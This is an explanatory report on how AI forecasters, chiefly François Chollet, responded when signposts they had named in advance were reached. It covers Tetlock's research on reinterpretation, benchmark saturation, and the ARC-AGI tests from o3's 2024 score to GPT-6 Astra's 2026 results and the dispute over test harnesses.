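# How forecasters responded when AI signposts they had named in advance were reached

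## What is a signpost named in advance, and how can a forecaster respond when it is reached?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are hard to check because most of them concern a system that does not exist yet, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly a machine that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, though authors define it differently. A forecaster's timeline is the set of probabilities he or she gives to different arrival dates, but it is often published as a single median year. If that year is 2045, nobody will know for a long time how good the forecast was. Many researchers, critics and forecasters have therefore also named nearer events, such as an AI system reaching a certain test score, that would bear on how soon or by what route advanced AI will come. An observable event named in advance for this purpose is a signpost.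 AI systems reached many signposts between 2019 and 2026, though some came later than people had expected.

A large share of the signposts concern language models. A language model is a computer program that predicts which piece of text comes next. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside the program, using a very large amount of text, until it predicts well. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and write code. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

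*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), which describes a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". Planners write down the assumptions under a plan, ask which of them might fail, and decide in advance what they would see if one did. In one example, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The case for the platform assumed that gas prices would hold. Prices could collapse if European countries dropped their informal 35 percent limit on the Soviet share of their gas and oil markets, so Shell's planners watched for a political thaw and listed the people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev.

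Dewar and colleagues wanted a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, and they expected ambiguity to be the bigger problem. They imagined a future in which the United Nations replaces the United States as the world's policeman. One UN intervention would not establish that this had happened, and they judged that even interventions in all of the next seven conflicts would leave room for doubt, so somebody has to decide how many cases are enough. They found signposts for weapons easier, because everyone can see a demonstration of new technology. People usually want to learn from an AI test score whether a machine can reason or pick up an unfamiliar job, so although the score resembles a weapons demonstration, interpreting it is much closer to the United Nations case.

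The requirement that a signpost be genuine concerned deception, such as an opponent sending false messages. An AI test score can mislead without anyone intending to deceive, through contamination, which occurs when the text developers used to train a model contains the test questions or close copies of them. The model really did get that score, but the score doesn't show the ability it appears to show.

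### The parts of a stated condition

A stated condition is the signpost as its author worded it. A complete one has five parts:

- the event, for instance that a language model sits a graduate physics exam;
- the threshold, say a score of 80%;
- the date by which it must happen;
- the method clause, which fixes how the result must come about, for instance without training on past papers;
- the consequence for belief, meaning what the author will think, and how strongly, if the event occurs.

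Few published conditions have all five parts. Leaving out the date does the least harm, because a result can still bear on a belief whenever it arrives. The method clause matters because two systems can get the same score in very different ways. François Chollet's conditions for ARC, his collection of visual puzzles, concern method as well as score. Omitting the consequence for belief does the most harm, as two invented examples show.

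Suppose a critic predicts in 2021 that no language model will score 80% on a graduate physics exam before 2025 unless its makers train it on past papers. In 2024 a model scores 83% without being trained on past papers. Her prediction was wrong, but she never said what it was evidence for, so she can still think AGI is a century away without contradicting anything she wrote.

Now suppose an enthusiast writes in 2022, "I would be surprised if no AI system could do a programmer's full working week by the end of 2025." No such system exists by then. The enthusiast reports surprise but keeps a median date of 2029 for AGI. Again, nothing in the original sentence rules this out, because he didn't say how surprised he would be.

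Vague wording does similar harm when an author does name a consequence. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which argues for numerical predictions, cites research showing that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. A forecaster who writes that a result "might" change his mind has promised very little. The qualifier "all else equal" is no better, because all else is never equal outside a laboratory.

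### Four responses, and how to tell them apart

Suppose the critic states a complete condition in advance. She will raise her probability of AGI by 2040 from 10% to 30% if a language model reaches 80% on the exam before 2025 without training on past papers. When a model does this, she honors the condition if she accepts that it was met and moves to 30%. She reinterprets it if she accepts the score but gives it a different meaning from the one she stated beforehand, for example by saying that the exam rewards recall and staying at 10%. She replaces it if she sets a new test, for example by saying that original research in physics would change her estimate. She may also say nothing in public, which is common enough to count as a fourth response.

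If past papers turn up in the training data, the model has not met the condition, and a critic who points this out is applying her own method clause. A forecaster who moves to 30% as promised and then names a harder test for the next step has honored the condition, because the new test does not replace the promised change of view. Forecasters often reinterpret a condition and replace it at the same time. A forecaster who never stated a consequence can concede that the event happened but cannot, strictly, honor the condition.

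This report sorts cases by comparing, part by part, a forecaster's dated statements from before the event with those from after it. It doesn't consider motives, because someone protecting a reputation and someone who has found a real flaw in a test may write the same sentence, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. Cases with no known response need the most caution, since the forecaster may have responded in a talk or conversation that left no record.

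A forecaster's later recollection of a prediction does not count as a statement made before the event. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting experts' probabilities for political and economic events and then checking what happened. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that many of the experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had. Collins also reports, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that experts commonly excused their own failed predictions as near misses, but almost none extended that excuse to others whose predicted events had also failed to happen. This is a good reason to judge AI skeptics and enthusiasts by the same standard.

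Tetlock's chapter "Honoring Reputational Bets" covers how forecasters respond when their predictions fail. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists the defenses the chapter catalogs: the forecaster was only off on timing, it was a close call, or it was bad luck. If the forecaster had said beforehand that a failure would count against their view, each of these defenses is a reinterpretation, though it may still be true.

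### How far a result should move a belief

Reinterpretation can be calculated with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A forecaster updates a belief by expressing it as odds, multiplying the odds by this ratio, and converting the result back into a probability.

The numbers in this example are invented. A skeptic assigns a 20% probability to the claim that language models lead to AGI, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She says that a model has a 50% chance of reaching some benchmark score if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 50 / 10 = 5. When a model reaches the score, her odds should rise to 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, which is a probability of 1.25 / 2.25, or about 56%.

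After the event, however, she says that the score was never that unlikely on her view, and that 0.4 would have been fairer than 0.1. The ratio drops to 1.25, so her belief rises only to about 24%.

| | As stated before the event | As revised after it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the score if language models lead to AGI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the score if they do not | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 1.25 |
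| Belief once a model gets the score | 56% | 24% |
| Belief if no model gets the score | 12% | 17% |
| Overall probability of seeing the score | 18% | 42% |

A forecaster who reinterprets a signpost does not dispute the result, and she keeps her starting belief and the rule for updating it. She revises only the probability of the result if her own view is right. If the result is then equally likely whether her view is right or wrong (a ratio of 1), her belief does not change. However, a test that could never have counted against her view cannot support it either.

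The bottom row of the table is useful for checking a forecaster's claims against the record. A skeptic who says that the score was always fairly likely on her view implies that she had expected to see it with a probability of 42%, when her original figures put it at 18%. Her old essays and interviews can often show which probability better fits what she said at the time. Sometimes the revision is still correct. She may have learned, from something other than the score, that a simple trick solves most of the questions, in which case her original figure of 0.1 was a mistake.

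Enthusiasts can do the same thing with a missed milestone. Suppose someone is 80% confident that progress is fast. He says the chance that a certain robot won't exist by 2025 is 10% if progress is fast and 60% if it is slow. If no robot appears, his confidence should fall to 40%. But if he then decides that fast progress was quite compatible with no robot, and changes the 10% to 50%, his confidence falls only to 77%.

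Tetlock compared how far real experts revised their forecasts with how far their own earlier numbers required them to. He divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many small and sometimes conflicting ideas, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to every field. When a result surprised them, Collins reports, foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. In the invented example the full distance is about 36 points, so a typical fox would stop near 41% and a typical hedgehog near 27%, close to the skeptic who revised her 0.1. Readers therefore need a forecaster's written reasoning, as well as the final probability, to tell whether the forecaster reinterpreted the result or just revised too little. Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics and economics, and people who forecast AI may do better or worse.

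### Why benchmarks saturate

A signpost that depends on a benchmark has a further weakness, because benchmarks can become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks to see how common this is. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error (the variation expected from chance) and called the result R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), runs from 0 to 1. A value of 0.7 or more, which they call high, means that the gap is smaller than about 0.6 of a standard error, so the order of the top five could easily be luck. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

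The figure of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation. In computing the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 400 questions is treated as if it had 20. This makes more benchmarks look saturated. When they tried other settings, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only about one in five stayed in the same band. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models were all stuck at 40% would look saturated too. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and a new type of model may separate the scores again.

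Scores converge because models improve towards a test's maximum score, developers work on the same test for years, and public questions get into training data. Small tests stop distinguishing between models sooner, because chance variation hides the remaining differences. In the analysis by Akhtar and colleagues, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of convergence, though the rise with age, taken on its own, was not statistically significant (from 43% of benchmarks released in the past two years to 55% of those more than five years old). Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much.

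Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task, or that the test was too shallow or too noisy to show what they still get wrong. Tests can also understate what models can do. Akhtar and colleagues cite a review in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found that many of the tasks models often failed in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified had checks that reject working solutions.

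### The AI effect and the bad test

An older complaint is that people raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Pamela McCorduck observed in *Machines Who Think* (2004), her history of the field, that once a program solves a problem, people stop treating the problem as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that people often regard a system they understand as "just computation". This is called the AI effect, and chess and speech recognition are standard examples. The usual reply, which has some truth to it, is that the solved test was a bad test. People tend to pick tasks that people find hard, but Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old are difficult or impossible to give them. On this account, chess never measured what its admirers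 supposed, and they needed a chess program to find that out. Both the complaint and the reply are about people in general, so neither settles the case of a particular forecaster. A forecaster who called an exam shallow before any model passed it had already given a high probability to a pass that meant little, while one who first calls it shallow a week after the pass may be just as right about the exam but is revising the 0.1 they originally gave to such a pass.

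## What did François Chollet say an ARC score would show, and how did he read o3's?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test how well a machine handles problems that are new to it. Language models did badly on it for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored as high as 87.5%. Six months earlier, Chollet had answered questions at length about what such a score would mean, so his earlier views are unusually well documented.

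### Skill, intelligence and a sample puzzle

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a high score on a task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because its developers can raise the score by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by giving it an enormous number of examples. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. By this definition, if two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent.

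Chollet used this distinction to explain the AI effect, which he attributed to tests that put no conditions on how a system reaches its score. His own statements about ARC therefore nearly always include such a condition.

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new input, and produce the whole output grid. Here is a simplified version of one puzzle from the paper:

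- In the first pair, the input contains three blue crosses and one red square, and the output is a single blue cross. The rule might be to copy whatever is blue, to copy the cross, or to copy the shape that appears most often.
- In the second pair, the input contains four red squares and two blue crosses, and the output is a single red square. Only the third rule fits both pairs.
- The test input contains two blue crosses, one red square and five green triangles, so the answer is a single green triangle.

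To solve this puzzle, a person only has to count and to see a patch of colored cells as an object. Chollet calls such basics core knowledge, which also includes symmetry and simple physics, such as a ball bouncing off a wall. He says children have it by about age four. Each puzzle is supposed to have a new rule so that memorized answers don't help.

In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) writes that the 1,000 handmade tasks consist of 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 "semi-private" tasks on which companies can run their models over the internet, and 100 private tasks that stay offline. She puts average human performance at about 85%, an estimate based on parts of the training set, which is meant to be easier.

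In the 2019 paper, Chollet also suggested that a program with human-level performance on ARC would be able to learn a wide range of tasks that normally call for human-like intelligence, given only a handful of demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and warned that ARC might turn out to have shortcuts. He also listed the benchmark's weaknesses five years before a model did well on it, including that it might be too small and too uniform, and that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else.

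### What he said in June 2024

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the ARC Prize, a contest with a little over a million dollars in prizes. Half a million dollars would go to the first team to reach 85% with an open program that could run on limited hardware. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them both on the day of the launch, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, and asked Chollet several times what a high score would mean.

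Patel first asked whether a score of 80% from the biggest model a year later would mean that language models were on track for AGI. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that a model would reach that score. If one did, he said, "you would also have to look at how this was achieved", because a model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles might still be relying on memory. He conceded that this brute-force approach might work, since ARC was not a perfect benchmark. He gave no probability, so nobody can calculate how much the result should have changed his view.

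Patel then asked what GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, would have to do. Chollet replied with the clearest condition in the interview. He said it "would make me change my mind about LLMs" (large language models) if there were a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly novel relative to its training data. He would then think the model was on the path to AGI, and he would apply the same test to any other AI technique. He said how his view would change, but he gave no date or threshold. As with RAND's United Nations example, somebody has to decide how many cases are enough and which tasks are truly novel.

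Patel later returned to the score and asked whether we would be on track for AGI if a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text, reached 80% within a year. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet said, but he immediately added that he wanted to see that score from an LLM-type model trained only on core knowledge. When Patel objected, Chollet relaxed this condition to a model whose training data was not explicitly designed to anticipate the contents of the test.

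Patel (2024) released this exchange on June 13 as a separate clip titled *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*. In the clip's machine transcript, Patel's question ends with "then AGI", but in the edited transcript of the full interview, he asks whether we are then on track for AGI. The shorter wording could mean that the model would itself be AGI, and the clip's title encourages that reading. The title also changes Chollet's "quite possibly" to "probably".

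The rest of the interview supports the weaker reading. Patel's first question about 80% was explicitly about being on track. Near the end, Chollet said that a solution trained only on core knowledge, without brute forcing possible tasks, would probably be a huge milestone on the way to AGI, but not necessarily AGI itself. It would be a milestone, he said, because it could produce a problem-solving program from two or three examples, which he called a new way of programming computers. Over the whole conversation, Chollet did not promise to call an 80% model AGI, although a viewer of the clip alone could fairly think he had. He did say that a high score, reached in the right way, would be strong evidence of progress toward AGI.

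Chollet also described what he considered the right approach to ARC. Jack Cole, one of the leading entrants at the time, had scored 35% with a small language model. Cole had trained it on millions of computer-generated ARC tasks, which Chollet disliked, but he also retrained it briefly on each test puzzle's own demonstrations before asking for an answer. Chollet said that this second step made the method work, and that without it the score would be 1% or 2%. An ordinary LLM, he said, is frozen when people use it and learns nothing from the task it is given. He therefore already thought that ordinary LLMs lacked test-time adaptation, meaning any searching, reasoning or learning that a model does while it works on a new task.

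Chollet and Patel disagreed about how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning to models. Patel described friends who expected AGI within a couple of years. They agreed with Chollet that bigger models were not enough, but thought developers could soon train models to reason deliberately by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question, but his intuition was that deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part" and that scaling up a model's memory was easy. Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve.

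### What o3 scored

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, at an event where the ARC Prize organizers presented its results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote, reports that o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks with 6 attempts at each task and 87.5% with 1,024. As Mitchell understands it, the attempts were independent and the most common answer became the final one.

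o3 used an average of about 56,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt in both settings, calculated from the published totals. So the extra 12 points seem to have come from more attempts, since o3 did not reason longer on each one.

The extra attempts were expensive. At ARC Prize's current prices, last revised in December 2025, the smaller run cost $26 a task and the larger one $4,560 a task, or $456,000 in total. Soon after the announcement, Mitchell used figures of about $20 a task for the smaller run and more than $1 million in total for the larger one. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task.

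OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when Chollet published his analysis.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports much lower scores for it.

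| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on the semi-private tasks | Training on ARC tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 preview | 6 attempts per task | 75.7% | 300 public training tasks |
| December 2024 preview | 1,024 attempts per task | 87.5% | 300 public training tasks |
| April 2025 release | Low reasoning | 41% | None directly |
| April 2025 release | Medium reasoning | 53% | None directly |

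The released o3 answered 93 of the 100 tasks at medium reasoning, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high reasoning it answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left the 82% off its leaderboard because the tasks a model finishes first tend to be easier.

The two sets of scores cannot show how much the missing ARC training contributed to the drop, because OpenAI had changed several other things as well. The released o3 had less computing power available for each task, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. ARC Prize also thought that the released model had probably seen some ARC tasks anyway, since they are public.

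### Chollet's response, claim by claim

In his December analysis, Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. This is very close to the condition he had given Patel in June, when he asked for truly novel tasks and adaptation on the fly. He described the jump in scores as surprising and told readers that all intuition about AI capabilities would have to change. He also reported o3's cost and its training on ARC, but argued that the result was more than brute force.

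He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks, including about 9% of the public evaluation set even in the expensive setting. His other reason was that early tests suggested it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor on which he expected a smart person to score above 95%. This verdict is consistent with what he had said in June about a milestone, and conflicts only with the strong reading of the clip. ARC-AGI-2 was planned before o3's results. ARC Prize says it had been in preparation since 2022, and Chollet had announced a new version in the June interview because some of the original tasks were too alike.

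His third claim was that o3 "proves that architecture is everything". He meant that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these scores, and that progress depended on new ideas. The evidence for the first point is fairly good. Several years of larger models had moved the score from 0% to 5%, while simple programs that tried out combinations of operations had long ago reached up to 50%. The evidence did not establish the second point, because OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked. A new way of training an otherwise familiar model could also have produced the jump, and it is debatable whether that would be a new architecture.

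The fourth claim was a theory of how o3 worked, which Chollet labeled as speculation. It depends on an idea called program search. A computer looks for the rule of an ARC puzzle by trying combinations of basic grid operations, such as "find the separate objects", "count them" and "rotate", until one combination turns every demonstration input into the right output. This needs very few examples, but the number of combinations grows rapidly. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 100 million possible sequences of four and 10 billion of five. In the June interview, Chollet had proposed using a neural network to suggest which combinations to try first, much as a chess player considers only a few promising moves. He thought such a hybrid would solve ARC and was the best path to AGI.

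Chollet believed that o3 was doing something similar in ordinary language. Before answering, o3 writes out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps in text. Chollet treated each chain as a program, and supposed that o3 searched through many possible chains while a second model judged which were promising. This would let o3 build a new program for each new task, which he thought earlier LLMs could not do.

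He named two differences between this and the program search he had advocated:

- A chain of thought is text, and a computer cannot run it directly. If a candidate rule for the shapes puzzle is a piece of code, the computer can run it on the demonstrations and see whether the grids match. If the rule is an English paragraph, another model has to judge it, and that model may judge badly when the task is unlike anything in its training.
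- o3 could not learn by itself how to write and evaluate its programs. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google's DeepMind, became strong at board games by playing against itself. Chollet thought that o3 relied instead on examples of reasoning that human experts had written and labeled.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Mitchell quotes, thought the comparison with tree search was misguided. He suggested that o3 and its predecessor, o1, could each be a single language model producing text in the normal way, with no separate search. Mitchell did not know who was right. If Lambert was, o3 is harder to distinguish from the LLMs that Chollet had doubted.

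Chollet also offered a new criterion for AGI. He wrote that we will know it has arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In June he had not offered 80% on ARC as a test for AGI itself, so the new criterion did not move a goalpost he had set earlier. Its main weakness is that it would be hard to confirm that it had been met. Finding one such task would show that AGI has not arrived, but failing to find any may only mean that people have not looked hard enough. He also didn't say how easy a task must be for people, or how many people must find it easy.

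### Did training on ARC tasks void the result?

Some critics thought that it did, or at least that it made the score impossible to compare with those of earlier models. One argument is that a generally intelligent system should work out how to do ARC puzzles by itself, whereas o3 needed people to choose the puzzles and train it on them. If useful work requires thousands of such skills, and each needs its own training, then o3 is a long way from AGI. The usual reply is that almost every advance in machine learning involves some change in the training data, so a rule that strict would cast doubt on nearly all of them.

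Mitchell made a more careful objection. She listed the assumptions that had attracted her to ARC: a solver should need little or no training on ARC itself, it should learn each rule from a few demonstrations, and ideally it should use little computing power. The winners of the 2024 contest had violated all three, and she thought o3, though its performance was "quite amazing", had clearly violated the last. She wondered how much the 300 training tasks mattered, and above all whether o3 had grasped the general ideas behind the puzzles. A program that had learned to play the video game Breakout very well did far worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. She wanted to know whether o3 would fail similarly on variants of puzzles it had solved.

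That last question was still open in 2026. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the original ARC as nearly saturated and examines whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it on closely related tasks.

By Chollet's own standards, though, training on 300 tasks does not disqualify o3's result. His 2019 paper allows solvers to use the training set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, describes those tasks as a way to give test-takers all the core knowledge they need. The report came after the o3 result, but Chollet had said much the same beforehand. When Patel suggested in June 2024 that some fine-tuning must be valid, Chollet agreed, adding only that it should not take tens of millions of tasks. He called it cheating to generate so many puzzles that some were bound to resemble the test, which would take far more than 300 public tasks.

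The weak point in this defense is that OpenAI never said what else it had done. Mitchell saw no sign that it had expanded the 300 tasks into a larger set, as the contest entrants had, but she was not certain. Chollet had said that one must look at how a high score was achieved, but in December 2024 people outside OpenAI could learn little about how o3 had achieved its score. He accepted it anyway, which was lenient by the standard he had set in June.

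### Did he keep his word?

Some readers complained that Chollet never admitted he had been wrong, and instead presented o3 as a different kind of system from the LLMs he had criticized. The complaint is partly right. His analysis does not mention that six months earlier he had doubted an LLM would reach 80% within a year, or that his intuition was that deliberate reasoning would be the very hard part. Patel's friends, who had expected developers to add deliberate reasoning to language models fairly soon, were much closer on that question than Chollet was.

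Whether Chollet was also wrong about LLMs depends on what counts as an LLM. In June he had described one as a frozen model that answers without adapting to the task. By that definition, o3 supports his view, because the systems that fit his description had stayed near 5%. He had also said beforehand that a high-scoring system would probably combine a language model with some kind of search, so he did not invent the distinction after seeing the score. But Patel had asked about whatever models the big companies would have in a year, and most people saw o3 as OpenAI's newest language model. Chollet himself had asked for "an LLM-type model" and for cases that would change his mind "about LLMs". In December he said that o3 had overcome the basic limitation of LLMs, which did not require him to change his earlier opinion of them.

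The case that he kept his word is stronger for his wider condition, which covered any AI technique. He had said that if a system adapted to novelty on the fly, he would think it was on the path to AGI. He accepted that o3 adapted in this way, and described its method as a powerful way to build systems that can handle arbitrary tasks. In January 2025 he added on Bluesky that passing ARC meant a system had more than zero fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), but gave little indication of how much. This is more modest than the "huge milestone" he spoke of in the June interview, but it is still a real concession, because he had told Patel that scaling up LLMs did not increase their intelligence "one bit".

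Chollet gave the same explanation of the result in a 2025 talk, summarized in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He said that research turned to test-time adaptation in 2024, and that a specialized version of o3 now matched people on ARC. He contrasted it with GPT-4.5, a much larger model of the older kind, which had reached only about 10%.

In 2025 Chollet said that his estimate of the time remaining until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. His June 2024 interview can't confirm the ten-year figure, because he gave no date for AGI in it. If that figure is accurate, his view changed more than his December analysis would suggest.

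## What happened when models also solved the ARC tests that followed?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Knoop founded to run their contest, released a second test, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and a third, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. The best models initially scored near zero on both. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the ARC-AGI-3 results a major milestone but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. This response was consistent with most, but not all, of ARC Prize's earlier statements.

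### Harder grids, then games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2 kept the colored grids of the first test, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out what a symbol stands for. According to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for a task in the first test and about 300 seconds for one in the second. Only two people had taken the private part of the first test, scoring 97% and 98%, but ARC Prize tried ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 members of the public. Each task it kept was solved by at least two of them.

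ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. In one public game, the player steers around a map and has to transform a symbol until it matches another object. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept the other 110 private. It deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and also harder.

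In the first two tests, a solver only had to produce the right answer. In ARC-AGI-3, the score also depends on how many actions the player uses. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the number of actions the model took and squares the result. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished that level. If it is 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 1/15, or about 6.7%.

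When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. One person playing all 135 might do much worse.

### What ARC Prize said a high score would mean

ARC Prize presented ARC-AGI-2 as a way to guide research. ARC Prize intended a high score as a sign of progress toward AGI, not as proof of AGI.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, published on March 25, 2026, described the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can explore and adapt in unfamiliar situations, but did not say what closing that gap on the test would prove. The technical paper defined beating the test as matching or exceeding human action efficiency on games the system was seeing for the first time, averaged across all the private games. It called the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target"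 that would require new versions of the test as AI improved.

After Astra's results, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* said that ARC Prize had made clear at launch that "saturating the benchmark would not represent 'proof of achieving AGI.'" The phrase "proof of achieving AGI" does not appear in the March announcement or the April version of the technical paper. ARC Prize may have used it elsewhere, perhaps at the launch event, where Chollet talked with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The idea itself is compatible with the technical paper's remark about a moving target.

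Other ARC Prize statements went further and said what would count as AGI. An undated page introducing the test says that we can declare that AGI has arrived when an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* opened with "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human." It then said that AGI did not yet exist and called the new data on human players "the receipt".

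### The forecast for ARC-AGI-2

Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%, although he had been writing about the December preview. He also forecast that a smart person would score above 95%. ARC Prize's human study doesn't test that forecast, because it shows only that at least two people solved each task, not what one person would score on the whole set.

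Models then improved quickly. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the best contest entry reached 24% on the private tasks by November 2025, at 20 cents a task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and the company Poetiq raised that to 54% with software that made the model keep revising its answers, at $31 a task. By September 2026, the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed five models with scores between 89% and 95%.

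ARC Prize suspected that some of this improvement came from training on ARC-like puzzles. While solving a task, Gemini 3 Deep Think had written "Target is Green (3)" and identified magenta as 6. ARC uses these color codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colors. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how many points the model gained from it. ARC Prize said that it could not measure the effect or tell whether any company had intended it. The concern predated these scores, since Chollet had objected to mass training on lookalike puzzles in June 2024. ARC Prize's technical paper still treats progress on ARC-AGI-2 as confirmation that models had become good at reasoning.

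### From under 1% to 99.9% in five months

ARC-AGI-3 lasted a much shorter time than its predecessors. The Decoder reported at launch that the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had scored 0.37%. Claude Opus 4.6 led ARC Prize's April figures with 0.50%. ddxgz noted with surprise in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that the next models did no better.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | What the model kept between moves |
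|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.37%, or 0.50% in April's figures | Its visible replies |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Its visible replies |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Its visible replies |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's official setup |
| After Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, run by OpenAI | 38.3% | Its hidden reasoning and a summary of older moves |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | Notes it chose to carry forward |
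| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | Its hidden reasoning and a compacted history |

The two scores for GPT-5.6 Sol led to an argument about how to test models fairly. A harness is the software that controls what a model can see, remember and use during a test. Models like Sol reason at length before they reply, and users don't see most of that reasoning. ARC Prize's official harness discarded this hidden reasoning after every move, so Sol could remember only what it had written down outside it.

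OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings from its own programming interface, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. One setting kept the hidden reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarized older parts of the game when the record grew too long, instead of dropping them. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its setup. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for everyone to keep scores comparable. It was also disputed whether the older type of interface used for Sol lacked features that Anthropic's interface already gave Claude.

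Chollet ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", which he could accept if testers reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize therefore tested Astra both ways. The Standard harness let it keep only the notes it chose to write, while the Provider Adapter preserved its hidden reasoning and compacted long conversations. Astra scored much higher with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort. Even with the effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, compared with its best result of 62.7% with the Standard harness. What Astra could remember evidently mattered more than how long it reasoned before each move. The 99.9% was the best of six runs, but the worst was 96.7%, so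 picking the best made little difference.

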